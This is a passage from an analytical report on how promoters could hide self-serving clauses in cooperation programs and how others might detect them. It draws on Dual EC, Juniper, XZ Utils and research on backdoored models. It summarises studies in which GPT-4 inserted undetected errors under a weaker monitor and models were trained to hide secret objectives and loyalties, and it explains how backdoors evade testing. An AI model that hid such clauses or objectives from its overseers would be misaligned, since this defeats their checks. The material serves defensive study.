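On these curves P is always some multiple of Q, say P = dQ. Someone who knows d can multiply the visible point by it:

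d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP.

That gives the next state and therefore all later output. The generator omits 16 bits of each output, but that leaves only 65,536 possibilities to try at most.

The number d exists for any choice of P and Q, so the risk depends on whether anybody knows it. The designers know d if they picked a secret number and computed Q from it, but nobody does if they picked Q by a verifiably random procedure. Both methods produce ordinary-looking points, and telling them apart would require solving the problem on which elliptic-curve cryptography depends. A reader of the standard therefore has to ask where Q came from, because the text contains no suspicious clause in either case.

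### How Dual EC became a standard

In *Dual EC*, Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen (2015) reconstruct the history from drafts, emails and documents that NIST released under freedom-of-information requests. The full design appeared in a June 2004 draft of an American industry standard. A month later, Don Johnson of the security company Entrust presented it at a NIST workshop. The design was obviously slow, but in his slides Johnson promised "increased assurance" in return. As far as Bernstein and colleagues know, no document published at the time named the NSA as the design's source.

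In October 2004 John Kelsey of NIST asked Johnson where Q came from. Johnson replied that it was in essence the public key for some random private key, and a private key of that kind would open the backdoor. He added that the designers could have generated Q in a more neutral way, but that the NSA had blocked the idea and he was not allowed to discuss it publicly. Kelsey wrote in 2014 that he had missed the significance of Johnson's reply. He was not an expert on elliptic curves. In one draft he marked "the limit of my competence" and asked for help from "the NSA guys", among others.

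Two people at the cryptography company Certicom had discovered the attack by January 2005 but apparently did not tell the committee. Niels Ferguson of Microsoft did report it that year. According to Kelsey, the NSA answered that it had generated the points "in a secure, classified way" and wanted existing devices that used them to qualify for government certification. NIST then added an appendix on generating replacement points, but it advised against using them and kept a rule that only products with the original points could be certified.

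In spring 2006, outside cryptographers showed that Dual EC's output was biased, a basic failure for a random number generator. Discarding more bits of each output would have removed the known bias and also closed the backdoor, but NIST kept the full output. By then the international standards body ISO had already adopted Dual EC. In 2003, 19 of the 24 voting countries had approved an ISO draft, but the United States objected to all of it and offered a 153-page replacement that included Dual EC.

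### A public warning and a paid default

In August 2007 Ferguson and his colleague Dan Shumow described the attack at a major cryptography conference, in *On the Possibility of a Back Door in the NIST SP800-90 Dual Ec Prng*. They had replaced Q with a point whose secret they knew, and in every experiment 32 bytes of output were enough to identify the generator's state. They said in their slides that they were not accusing NIST of planting a backdoor and did not know whether the designer had the secret. They suggested discarding more output and giving each copy of the generator its own random Q. In November the security writer Bruce Schneier brought the warning to a wider audience with an essay in *Wired*, *Did NSA Put a Secret Backdoor in New Encryption Standard?* NIST replied that it had no evidence that anyone held the secret numbers, and did not change the standard.

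Most cryptographers now considered Dual EC dead, but it was the default generator in BSAFE, a toolkit that RSA Security sold to other software makers. Menn (2013), in *Secret contract tied NSA and security industry pioneer*, reported for Reuters that RSA had received $10 million in a deal that made Dual EC the default. This was more than a third of what the relevant division had earned in the previous year. According to Computerworld, the Reuters report also said that RSA's adoption had helped the NSA persuade NIST to approve the design. NIST later explained that it had changed so little because the Defense Department was already using the generator. Early adoption therefore helped Dual EC win the approval that would attract more users.

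More than 50 certified products included Dual EC, but Menn describes RSA as the only major adopter to make it a default. In the certified version of OpenSSL, a widely used free library, the self-test failed whenever somebody selected Dual EC. Bernstein and colleagues guess that nobody used it there, although some users may have quietly fixed the bug. Approval as a standard got Dual EC into many products, but few people seem to have used it unless a supplier had chosen it for them.

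In September 2013, newspapers reported on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, and NIST advised against using Dual EC within days. The following April, NIST (2014) removed Dual EC from a draft revision of the standard, citing its own evaluation and the lack of public confidence. The final revision kept the other three generators.

### What the record proves about intent

The mathematics is certain, and the emails and drafts document the NSA's role in the design, the blocked alternative and the certification rule. The evidence for the payment is weaker, since Menn's account rests on two unnamed sources. RSA "categorically" denied having entered a secret contract to include a *known* flawed generator, in a statement quoted in HotHardware's *RSA Categorically Denies $10 Million Secret Contract with NSA*. That wording does not rule out a payment to include a generator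 that RSA believed was sound, and Princeton's technology-policy centre, CITP, called the statement a "quasi-denial". Some of Menn's sources said that government officials had misled the company.

Nobody has published d, so the claim that the NSA kept it is an inference. The leaked documents describe a programme to insert vulnerabilities into commercial encryption and to influence standards, and *The New York Times* reported that internal memos appeared to confirm that the agency had engineered this weakness. In the NIST Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology's *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014), the Princeton computer scientist Edward Felten judged it "highly likely" that the NSA had created a trapdoor, and thought that NIST had believed in good faith that there was none.

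Richard George, a former technical director at the NSA, gave an innocent explanation in 2014. He said the agency wanted the generator in the standard for its own use, expected nobody else to want something so ugly and slow, and was happy for others to use their own constants. This is hard to reconcile with the certification rule or the reported payment, and Bernstein and colleagues know of no public comment from the NSA on either. George also challenged critics to generate their own constants and recover the output in practice. A team that included Bernstein and colleagues did so in 2014. After the team put its own constants into BSAFE, a small computing cluster could break a connection in at most 2.4 seconds for the C version and up to 64 minutes for the Java version. These tests show what someone who held d could do, but not whether the NSA held it.

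A change to the standard in March 2007 is harder to interpret. The 2006 version let software mix in extra input, which often broke the backdoor. The new version added a step that made the backdoor work again. The stated purpose of this step was to protect earlier numbers if somebody stole the state, but Bernstein and colleagues point out that a simpler change would have done this better. They reasonably suspect that the step was meant to restore the backdoor, but they infer this motive from its effect, and clumsy engineering could have produced the same text.

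A NIST employee told the reviewers that the agency had asked, "Do we think there is a trapdoor?" The agency should have asked whether to include an algorithm that *could* have one. Someone reviewing a cooperation program can ask the same question about a credential or a proof-checking service without proving anything about the promoter's intentions.

### The Juniper incident

A promoter that trusts itself with a backdoor may still lose control of it. In 2008, the network equipment maker Juniper Networks added Dual EC to the operating system of its NetScreen devices, using its own Q. *Where Did I Leave My Keys?*, a technical reconstruction of what followed, could not establish how Juniper had generated this constant or whether anybody knew its secret. The software was supposed to pass Dual EC's output through a second generator as a safeguard, but a programming error kept that generator from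 running in the default configuration. The same release also lengthened some of the random values that the devices sent unencrypted. They went from 20 bytes to 32, and the attack needs at least about 26.

In 2012 an unknown intruder got into Juniper's source code and replaced the Dual EC constant Q. Official releases carried the new constant for more than three years, and the intruder could presumably decrypt customers' traffic. In October 2013 Juniper assured customers that its devices used Juniper's own points and the second generator, but both statements were wrong. Output from the old and new constants looks equally random, so testing it could not have revealed the swap. Juniper found the unauthorised code in an internal review in December 2015. It first restored the old Q, and committed to removing Dual EC only after the press covered the researchers' results.

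The intruder needed to change very little because anyone with the right secret could already exploit Juniper's software. Making a clean program exploitable in this way would have taken far more extensive changes, which reviewers would have been more likely to notice. A cooperation program with a hidden clause has the same weakness. Suppose the clause recognises insiders by checking a credential against a stored public key. Anyone who can replace the key becomes the new insider and earns 4 from each user of the default. The promoter's own agents then earn 3 instead of 4, or 1 if they don't notice the change and keep defecting.

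### XZ Utils: trust in a maintainer

A supplier can also introduce a backdoor long after everyone has accepted a design. XZ Utils is a data-compression package that nearly every Linux system includes. In 2021 somebody using the name Jia Tan began contributing improvements. Other accounts, which investigators suspect were fake, complained about slow progress and pressed the volunteer who ran the project to share control. Jia Tan eventually gained authority to publish releases. Two of these, in February and March 2024, contained code that would have let the holder of a private key run commands on some servers through SSH, the standard system for remote login.

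The package's design had nothing to do with this. Users relied on a maintainer with a record of useful work, and on the assumption that the release files matched the public source code. They did not match. The public code held the harmful data, disguised as test files, but the complete script that activated it was only in the release archives from which distributors built their packages. (Reproducible builds, which let others check that a finished program comes from its published source, address part of this problem.)

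Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that logins on a test machine were using too much processor time and taking about half a second longer than before. He traced the delay to XZ and published his findings on 29 March 2024, five weeks after the first affected release. By then the backdoor had reached several test and frequently updated versions of Linux, but not the stable versions that most servers run. Nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan was. Freund found the backdoor because it slowed logins, so a more efficient one might have lasted much longer.

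### Rambus: an alleged tilt with no security flaw

A standard can also work well for all its users and still enrich its promoter. Rambus, which develops and licenses memory technology, belonged to JEDEC, the industry body for memory-chip standards, from 1992 to 1996. JEDEC adopted a standard for SDRAM, a type of memory, in 1993 and one for its successor, DDR, several years later. Starting in 2000, Rambus demanded royalties from chip makers, claiming that its patents covered features of both standards.

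The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US competition law, issued a complaint against Rambus in 2002. An administrative judge dismissed it, but in 2006 the commissioners unanimously found that Rambus had deceived JEDEC about its patent plans and unlawfully monopolised four memory technologies. They then capped its royalties, but a federal appeals court in Washington overturned their decision in April 2008. The commission had concluded that if Rambus had disclosed its plans, JEDEC would have either chosen other technologies or demanded a promise of reasonable royalties. The court held that escaping such a promise might raise prices but did not in itself harm competition. It also seriously doubted the evidence that Rambus had broken JEDEC's vague disclosure rules. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2009, so the finding of deception was never upheld on appeal.

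A promoter of a cooperation program could likewise hold a patent on the method it recommends. Inspecting the code would not reveal the patent, and insiders would gain through licence fees while the agents' payoffs looked equal.

### What the cases have in common

| Case | Who promoted the design or change | What made it acceptable | Who could have checked | Time to exposure | Cost to the promoter |
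|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dual EC | The NSA, partly through NIST and RSA | Official approval, certification and default status | NIST, RSA and outside cryptographers | 14 months from NIST's approval to the public warning, 7 years to the leaks | A reported $10 million, and lost trust |
| Juniper | An unknown intruder | Customers' trust in official updates | Juniper | Over 3 years | Loss of access; no known penalty |
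| XZ Utils | "Jia Tan" | Years of useful contributions | Other developers and distributors | 5 weeks from the first affected release | Over two years of work |
| Rambus (alleged) | Rambus | Members' belief that they knew of the relevant patents | JEDEC members, in part | About 7 years from the first standard to the royalty demands | Years of litigation, but no lasting order from the commission |

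In every case somebody could have checked, but had reason to think that somebody else already had or that there was no need. Reviewers also have limited time, and Bernstein's *Standardization for the black hat*, a satirical talk addressed to would-be saboteurs, recommends flooding them with work. While roughly 200 cryptographers examined the candidates in an open competition to design one new standard, NIST published about a dozen other documents that also needed review.

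A standard can stay in use after a possible tilt is exposed. NIST did not advise people to stop using Dual EC until six years after Shumow and Ferguson's warning. Much of the harm then fell on the organisations that had vouched for the design. According to Threatpost, Ron Rivest, a cryptographer on the review panel, wrote that few users may have suffered but that the damage to NIST's credibility was considerable. A promoter who works through a trusted body can therefore leave that body with much of the blame.

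These cases are famous because somebody exposed them. They show that interested parties can get suspect designs adopted, but they can't be used to estimate how often this happens or how long the average tilt lasts.

### How far the analogy extends to cooperation programs

The analogy is closest in how the designs would be adopted. Developers who choose a cooperation program will often lack the time or expertise to examine it, as Kelsey did with elliptic curves, and will rely on approvals, certificates and whatever their tools already include. Such a program could even contain a backdoored random number generator, since the ε-grounded fair bot relies on random draws that its counterparts cannot predict.

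The comparison with Dual EC is weaker on concealment. An honest and a dishonest version of Dual EC could have the same text except for the value of Q. *How to manipulate curve standards* (Bernstein, Chou and colleagues, 2014) examines a similar worry about the curves themselves. In a cooperation program, a rule such as "cooperate with any program that bears this mark" has to appear somewhere in the code, and a reader who finds it can ask who bears the mark. A short program with no unexplained constants has no comparable place to hide a bias, though a program that relies on keys, random numbers or an outside prover does.

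The harm from a hidden clause is also more visible to its victims. An eavesdropper who knows d only has to listen, and the people whose messages it reads see no loss. An insider has to defect to benefit from a hidden clause, so the user loses its gain from cooperating and has a record of the encounter. Counterparts that read a cooperation program's code can also benefit, by copying an insider's mark. Shumow and Ferguson, by contrast, could only publish their discovery, because exploiting it required d, which they did not have.

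Counterparts have less incentive to probe if the trigger is a credential that outsiders cannot forge. A counterpart that finds the clause then gains nothing directly, and it gets a payoff of 3 from the default's users whether or not the clause is there. The users have the strongest reason to look because they lose from the clause, but they may be the least likely to read a program they adopted to save time.

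Dual EC is a discouraging case because BSAFE still had it as the default in 2013, six years after the public warning, even though a company could have switched to another generator without coordinating with anyone. Two devices can communicate securely even if they generate their random numbers differently, and NIST's own standard offered three alternatives, all eligible for certification.

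## How could others detect a tilted design?

Developers who receive a default from someone else can test it, read it, ask for a proof about it, or watch what happens once their agents use it. Each check catches some tilts and misses others, so a promoter who knows which check developers rely on can choose a tilt it misses.

### Swapping roles and looking for a better reply

The easiest check is to have the same two agents play twice, swapping roles the second time. Under the proportional split, an agent that gets 80 of a saving of 100 as the larger buyer gets 20 as the smaller one, and the difference shows how uneven the terms are. Whether the terms favour the promoter also depends on whose agents usually place the larger orders.

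A role swap won't expose a clause that favours marked agents in either role. The marked default described earlier cooperates unconditionally with the promoter's marked agents and acts as a fair bot toward everyone else. Two unmarked agents that use it get 3 each, whichever role they have. Even if the testers get hold of an insider, the roles look equal:

| | Role 1 | Role 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First game | default user gets 0 | insider gets 4 |
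| After the swap | insider gets 4 | default user gets 0 |
| Average for the role | 2 | 2 |

The testers would have to compare the agents, which got 4 and 0 in both games. They can do that only if they have an insider.

Others can also look for a profitable deviation. If two copies of the default are a program equilibrium, no other program can earn more than 3 against it. A marked program that defects earns 4, so finding one refutes the promoter's claim. But if the mark is a credential, only someone with the secret key can write such a program, so an outsider's failed search is only weak evidence that no profitable deviation exists.

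Testers with the source code can replace the promoter's public key with one of their own, issue a credential to a test agent, and see whether the agent can exploit the default. Shumow and Ferguson used a similar method when they replaced a constant in Dual EC. The test shows what the holder of the original key could do, but not whether anyone intends to do it.

The search for deviations misses stable but uneven arrangements, such as the one where one player always cooperates and the other cooperates only 60 per cent of the time. A role swap exposes that arrangement immediately, so developers need both checks.

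### The limits of random testing

Some developers will not be able to read the code, for example because the default runs on the promoter's server. They can still run it against many sample counterparts. Suppose the trigger is a string of 40 random bits. There are 2⁴⁰ such strings, or about 1.1 trillion, so the chance that a billion random tests include the right one is about

10⁹ ÷ (1.1 × 10¹²) ≈ 0.0009, or 0.09 per cent.

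Even this assumes that every test counterpart defects. The default would cooperate with a cooperative counterpart whether or not the clause was there.

| Length of trigger | Possible triggers | Chance that a billion random tests include it |
|---|---|---|
| 20 bits | about 1 million | almost 100% |
| 30 bits | about 1.1 billion | 61% |
| 40 bits | about 1.1 trillion | 0.09% |
| 128 bits | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ | about 3 in 10³⁰ |

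A tester with a fast computer could still find a 40-bit trigger. At a million tests a second, the tester would have an even chance of succeeding in just under nine days. But each extra bit doubles that time, and the promoter can add bits with almost no effort.

Testing also has a more general weakness, which Duclaux and colleagues describe in their work on programs that can see only part of each other. If others can observe a program only on certain test inputs, its owner can change what it does on all other inputs without anyone noticing. They prove that when both players can make such changes, the program game has no stable pure-strategy outcomes beyond those of the original game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that leaves only mutual defection. Tests can therefore support cooperation only if programs cannot distinguish a test from a real encounter.

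### Demanding a proof with the design

No tool can correctly report, for every program, whether it contains a hidden clause. This follows from a theorem Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953. Rice's theorem covers any property that concerns what programs do, as long as some programs have the property and others lack it. No algorithm can decide correctly, for every program, whether it has such a property.

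No algorithm can always tell whether a default contains a hidden clause that insiders can exploit. For any program M, a designer can write a default that first runs M for as many steps as there are characters in the counterpart's code. If M has stopped by then and the counterpart bears the mark, the default cooperates unconditionally. Otherwise it acts as a fair bot. Insiders can make their code as long as they like by adding comments, so they can exploit this default if and only if M eventually stops. A perfect detector of hidden clauses would therefore reveal whether M stops, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine this for every program.

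With a limit on the length of counterparts' code, testers could in theory try every possible counterpart, but there would be too many to try in practice. With 64 permitted characters, there are about 10¹⁸⁰⁶ possible texts of 1,000 characters.

Rice's theorem still allows proofs about particular programs, so developers can ask the promoter to supply a proof with the design and reject any design that comes without one. George Necula proposed this arrangement for ordinary software in the 1990s under the name *proof-carrying code*. The supplier has the hard task of finding a proof, while the user only has to run a fairly simple program that checks it. However, developers will sometimes reject an honest design because nobody has managed to prove what it does.

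The promoter and the developers also have to agree on what to prove. For the Prisoner's Dilemma, a natural specification is that, for every possible counterpart, if this program cooperates, so does the counterpart. Critch and colleagues show that DUPOC, the proof-based fair bot, meets this specification if its proof system is sound, meaning that the system proves only true statements.

The marked default violates the specification because it cooperates with marked programs that defect, so the promoter cannot prove in a sound proof system that it meets the specification. This holds however long the trigger is and even if the key is secret, because the specification covers every possible counterpart, including those with a valid credential. A proof therefore rules out the kind of clause that random tests miss.

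The specification would also exclude the ε-grounded fair bot, which is honest but cooperates with a constant defector with probability ε. Developers who want to allow this design could instead require that no counterpart earn more than 3 on average. The ε-grounded fair bot meets this requirement if ε is at most 2/3, but the marked default still fails it.

Some tilted designs meet both specifications. For example, a default whose prover fails on one outsider in five still never cooperates with a defector. To rule this out, developers would also need to prove that the default cooperates with a stated range of outside programs. They would need another specification for the division of gains, such as a formula for each buyer's share that depends only on the sizes of the orders.

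### What machine-checked proofs have established

People easily make mistakes about programs that reason about each other. Critch and colleagues described a program called DIMCID, which defects if it can prove that its cooperation would imply its counterpart's defection. They stated that DIMCID cooperates with an unconditional cooperator, but Duclaux and colleagues proved that it defects against every program once its search limit is high enough.

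DIMCID always defects, although its rule sounds conditional. It defects if it finds a proof of the statement "if DIMCID cooperates, its counterpart defects". Once it defects, the statement has a false premise and is true whatever the counterpart does. By Löb's theorem, DIMCID can therefore find the proof against anyone. The specialists who proposed the program had not noticed this, and a promoter who wanted to mislead people could presumably write something harder to understand.

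Duclaux and colleagues avoid such mistakes by writing their proofs in Lean, a language in which a small program called the kernel checks every step. Language models wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines, but the kernel rejects an invalid proof whoever wrote it. One proof shows that DUPOC and CIMCIC never cooperate with a program that defects against them, whatever their search limits. Duclaux and colleagues also settled 69 of the 78 possible pairings among twelve programs.

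The other nine pairings depend on an open question about how long certain proofs have to be. CupodTrollBot, which treats one named program differently from all others, shows how the difficulty arises. It searches for a proof that its counterpart is an exact copy of CUPOD, the mirror image of DUPOC, and defects if it finds one. Otherwise it cooperates.

DUPOC is not a copy of CUPOD, so CupodTrollBot cooperates with it. But to cooperate in return, DUPOC has to prove, within its own search limit, that CupodTrollBot's search will fail. Nobody knows whether a short enough proof exists. If none does, DUPOC defects against a program that cooperates with it. A clause directed at one program can thus prevent mutual cooperation with another program that the clause never applies to.

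It is also harder to guarantee that a default will cooperate with honest outsiders than to guarantee that nobody can exploit it. The proof that DUPOC cannot be exploited holds for every search limit, but the proof that it cooperates with an unconditional cooperator holds only above some unspecified limit. A developer worried about a prover that works better for insiders would need to know that limit, or have a separate proof for each type of outsider.

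All of these results depend on the Lean kernel, Lean's three standard axioms, an existing library of mathematical logic and ten definitions. The definitions specify, for example, what counts as a program and how to measure the length of a proof. A sceptical reader can concentrate on the definitions and leave most of the 159,000 lines to the kernel. But the results describe idealised programs whose searches would take far too long to run. A company that ships a Python version of DUPOC would have to show separately that its code matches the definitions.

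### Compilers, builds and second versions

A proof about source code is of little use if the computer runs something else. In 1984 Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, described how this could happen through a compiler, the program that translates source code into machine instructions. His compiler added a secret way in when it compiled the program that handles logins. When it compiled a clean copy of the compiler's own source code, it altered the new compiler so that it would tamper with both programs in the same way. Anyone could then read the source code of either program and find nothing wrong.

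A compiler could do the same to a cooperation program. Counterparts would read the code of a clean fair bot, possibly with a valid proof attached, while the computer ran the marked default.

In 2005, David A. Wheeler proposed *diverse double-compiling*, a test for such compilers. The testers compile the suspect compiler's source code with an unrelated compiler, then use the result to compile the same source code again. If the suspect compiler came from that source code, the second result should match it bit for bit. This works only if compiling the same code always gives the same output and the unrelated compiler doesn't contain the same trick. Even a match shows only that the compiler corresponds to its source code, so somebody still has to read the source code.

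Reproducible builds extend the comparison to other software. Several people build a program from the same source code, and if the resulting files differ, somebody's tools or downloads may have been tampered with. They have to start from the code that reviewers read, because the XZ attacker put the script that activated the backdoor only in the release archives. Reproducible builds don't detect a tilted clause in the source code, a biased registry or a tilted prover that runs on the promoter's server.

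Developers can also ask somebody to rewrite the program from its published rules without looking at the promoter's code. They could compare the two versions by running both against the same counterparts, but random comparisons will miss a 40-bit trigger for the same reason as before. Adopting the new version is more useful, because users of a robust design keep their partners when they switch and get rid of any hidden clause without having to find it.

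A second version does not help if the tilt is in the published rules. It may also repeat some of the first version's honest mistakes. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported an experiment in which programmers independently wrote 27 versions of a program to the same specification. In a million tests, different versions failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have by chance. Two provers from different teams may likewise struggle with the same unfamiliar style of code.

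### How well people and models read code

Most developers will have neither a proof nor a second version, and will hope that somebody has read the code. Experiments on security reviews suggest that one reader is not enough. In *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review*, Edmundson and colleagues (2013) hired 30 developers to examine a small web application with known vulnerabilities. None found all the vulnerabilities, and more experienced developers were not reliably better at finding them. A hidden clause may be even harder to find, because these vulnerabilities were familiar types of mistake, whereas a promoter can disguise the clause as a feature.

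In *AI Control*, Greenblatt, Shlegeris and colleagues (2024) instructed GPT-4 to write programs with errors that the available tests would not catch, and had a weaker model, GPT-3.5, rate how suspicious each program looked. Having GPT-3.5 rewrite the suspicious programs worked substantially better than simple precautions. This is encouraging for developers who have to rely on a reviewer less capable than the design's promoter, but some flaws could still get through.

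Language models can also follow the kind of code that cooperation programs contain. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* tested this with 239 human-written strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The models read each strategy's code and predicted whether it would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time after the researchers removed comments and informative class names. When they replaced all the names with meaningless strings, its accuracy fell only to 84 per cent, so it was not just relying on names. Strategies that made random choices were harder to predict.

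These figures do not measure how often a model would find a hidden clause. The marked default always cooperates with an unconditional cooperator, so a model that answered every question in this test correctly would classify it as cooperative. The strategies also came from a public library, and presumably few if any of their authors were trying to mislead a reader. Newer models would probably score higher on the same test, but that would not show how often they find hidden clauses.

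Researchers would learn more by planting a clause in half of a set of fair bots and asking reviewers to write a program that exploits each affected bot. The researchers could check the answers by running them, and use the clean bots to measure how often reviewers raise false alarms. For a clause that depends on a credential, reviewers could use the key substitution described earlier. Nobody seems to have run this experiment on cooperation programs.

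Reviewers also have to keep checking a default, because developers who inspect it only once give the promoter an opportunity to change it later. In Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's repeated games, the agents' programs made most use of the opponent's code in the first round and relied much more on the record of previous play in later rounds. The agents could still read the opponent's code between rounds.

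### When the design is a trained model

A developer could also train a neural network to read a counterpart's code or messages and decide whether to cooperate. The network's behaviour depends on a very large number of weights, so there may be no readable rule that others could check for a clause that tilts the design.

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) show that in some cases a supplier can hide a backdoor in a model so well that no feasible test will reveal it. In their example, a bank pays a supplier to train a model for approving loans. The supplier keeps a secret key that lets it get any rejected application approved by making a very small change, such as altering the last digits of the loan amount.

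A supplier can backdoor any classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) by adding a hidden check for a digital signature. An input that contains a valid signature gets whatever answer the supplier wants. Assuming that secure digital signatures exist, testers who lack the key and can only submit inputs and see the answers cannot feasibly find even one input on which the altered model and the original differ. Seeing some triggered inputs does not help an outsider make new ones. Someone who examines the network itself might find the signature check.

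The stronger result holds even when testers have the complete model and its training data. It applies to random Fourier features, a training method that uses randomly chosen features of the input. The supplier follows the agreed procedure on the agreed data but rigs the numbers that are supposed to be random. No efficient algorithm can distinguish the resulting model from a clean one, assuming certain lattice problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. Goldwasser and colleagues prove a similar result for a neural network with one hidden layer, under a different assumption.

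Neither of these methods resembles how companies train large language models, so the stronger result does not show that a supplier could hide a backdoor equally well in one. It does mean that developers cannot count on a general method for finding backdoors in weights. They could block this attack by choosing the random numbers themselves and having the supplier prove that it followed the procedure. This would help a developer who only wants to rent computing power, but not one who also depends on the supplier's expertise. A little extra training after delivery may not help, because the signature-based backdoors can survive it.

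An attacker who can only tamper with training data is in a weaker position. Kaneko (2026) argues in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that a backdoor that enters a model only through the labels on its training examples cannot be both effective and impossible to reconstruct. The attacker's training procedure must learn to recognise triggers from labelled examples, so a defender with equally many examples can run the same procedure and get a model that also recognises the triggers. If the triggers follow a rule that is too hard to learn, the attacker's training fails.

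Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters agreed with this. The attacker and the defender both succeeded when the secret rule was easy to learn, and both did no better than chance when it was hard. But the defender needs full access to the model and labelled examples of the trigger, which outsiders may not have until after they have been exploited. The theorem also does not apply if a promoter who trains the model chooses the random numbers or writes the weights directly.

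Developers may sometimes be able to remove a backdoor without finding it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing one's hands, which removes germs nobody can see. Its method builds on an old technique for using unreliable programs. Suppose a program adds numbers modulo n (wrapping around after n, as a clock does after 12) but gives a wrong answer for 15 per cent of inputs. To add x and y, one can choose a random number u, ask the program for x + u and y − u, and then ask it to add the two answers.

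The sum is the same, but each question now looks random, so corrupting the answer for x and y in particular achieves nothing. With three questions, the chance of an error is at most 45 per cent. Repeating the procedure with new random numbers and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely.

This works because addition has a known structure. Goldwasser and colleagues extend the approach to models for tasks whose correct answers are close to a linear function, a polynomial or certain other simple functions. Their method assumes nothing about the supplier's model, but it requires the correct answers to have this structure.

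A user can sometimes avoid a backdoor by working out the answer from the model's answers to other questions. This might work for some rules for dividing gains. Suppose that a model should pay each buyer 10 per cent of its order. For an order of 300, a user could ask about 120 and 180 and add the answers, 12 and 18. The model would then never receive a trigger tied to the figure 300. This example is only an analogy to what Goldwasser and colleagues prove, and they choose the questions more carefully. The approach probably would not work for deciding whether to cooperate with a program, since changing one character of the program's code can reverse its behaviour.

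Investigators can still look for hidden behaviour in language models, because most of it need not be as well hidden as cryptography allows. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model with a secret objective and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded, and the team that failed was the only one without access to the model's weights and training data.

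In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) repeated this kind of test on a larger scale, with an AI agent as the investigator. They trained 56 models to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, including secret loyalties, and not to confess to it. The investigator, based on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right.

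| What the investigator could use besides ordinary chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Raw text for the model to continue, with many generated prompts | 58.0% |
| Messages the model writes as if it were the user, with many generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Answers that the investigator begins and the model completes, with many generated prompts | 51.6% |
| Changes to the model's internal activity meant to make it honest | 22.3% |

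Tools that examined the models' internals helped less overall than generating many varied prompts. The results also depended on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. The best tool raised the success rate to as much as 87 per cent when a model had learned the behaviour from documents describing it. Most of the gains disappeared when a model had learned it from example conversations and was then trained more rigorously not to confess.

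These rates are probably too optimistic for a developer choosing a default. The investigator knew there was something to find, and ten guesses would mean a lot of accusations against a real supplier. All 56 models had a planted behaviour, so the rates don't measure how often an investigator would report one in a model that had none. None of the behaviours depended on a secret key, and some appeared in ordinary conversation.

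### Watching the results

Once agents are using a default, their owners can check whether its results match its guarantees. DUPOC should never cooperate with a program that defects, so a single record of it doing so means that the code has been changed, the prover has accepted something false, or the record is wrong. Software could check for this automatically and suspend the agent. Detection would be harder in business, where people may disagree about whether a late delivery counts as defection.

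Other tilts show up only over many encounters. If the prover fails on one outsider in five, 50 meetings between default users and outsiders will produce about ten failures, while 50 meetings with insiders will produce none. Such a difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it could still arise without any intent to favor insiders if the prover handles some styles of code better than others.

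It takes much longer to find a small loss in overall income. When one agent in a hundred is an insider, a user of the marked default loses 0.03 points per encounter on average. Suppose that payoffs also vary for other reasons, with a standard deviation of 1 point. The loss is twice the standard error, a common rough threshold for distinguishing an effect from chance, when the number of encounters n satisfies

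0.03 = 2 × 1/√n, which gives n ≈ 4,400.

A user with ten encounters a day would need about fifteen months to detect the tilt, while a hundred such users who pooled their records would need less than five days. This assumes they know what a clean program would have earned. If they have to find out by using a clean fair bot in a random half of their encounters, they need about 17,800 encounters in total.

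Comparing counterparts by owner is quicker, because the whole loss comes from insiders. The promoter can respond by spreading its agents over many apparent owners or by using the clause less often. Halving the frequency of exploitation halves the average loss and quadruples the number of encounters needed to detect the loss. The promoter could also save the clause for one very valuable transaction, and earlier records would then contain no sign of it.

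Monitoring is still the only one of these checks that can cover everything at once, including the prover, the registry, the random numbers and any updates. As APavlov showed, nobody can tell from a record of moves whether somebody arranged an advantage. But users don't need to know the promoter's intentions to stop using a program that costs them money.

### Who pays for the checks?

A thorough review can be worthwhile for all users together and still too expensive for any one of them. Suppose a review costs $50,000 and would certainly find any hidden clause that costs each user $200 a year. If one default in a hundred contains such a clause, a review saves each user $2 a year on average. It pays for itself within a year only if there are at least 25,000 users. They would have to contribute about $2 each, and everyone would prefer to let the others pay.

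One might offer a reward to anybody who finds a clause. Suppose that reviewers find half of the clauses that exist. A review that costs $50,000 then has only a 0.5 per cent chance of earning the reward, so the reward would have to be

$50,000 ÷ 0.005 = $10 million

for reviewers to break even. That is twice what 25,000 users would lose in a year if there were a clause. Paying reviewers for their time is cheaper when clauses are rare. Rewards may work better for the promoter's own employees, who might already know about a clause and would not have to search for it.

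The promoter could pay for the review, and an honest one might be glad to, but it would then also choose the reviewer, who would have a reason not to upset the client. A large buyer or an association of users would be a more trustworthy client, if one exists and is willing to publish the findings.

Proofs divide the work more conveniently. The promoter has to find the proof, each user can check it easily, and nobody has to trust a reviewer's judgement about the code. Somebody still has to write a specification that excludes the tilts people care about, but developers of many competing designs could share that work.

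## Do simplicity rules make hidden clauses harder to conceal?

Developers who cannot do a full review could instead agree on a *simplicity norm*, a rule to choose the shortest or plainest design that does the job. The argument for this norm has three premises: a promoter has to write a hidden clause somewhere, which makes the design longer; a short design has little room for unexplained text; and reviewers will ask about anything unexplained that they see. If all three are true, a promoter who adds a hidden clause will either lose to a shorter design or face awkward questions about the clause.

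### Measuring the length of a design

The usual measure of simplicity is *description length*. The Kolmogorov complexity of a text is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. *Constructing Perfect Steganographic Systems* (2008) notes that the choice of programming language changes this length by at most an additive constant. No algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity for every text, so in practice developers would compare the lengths of the programs that people submit.

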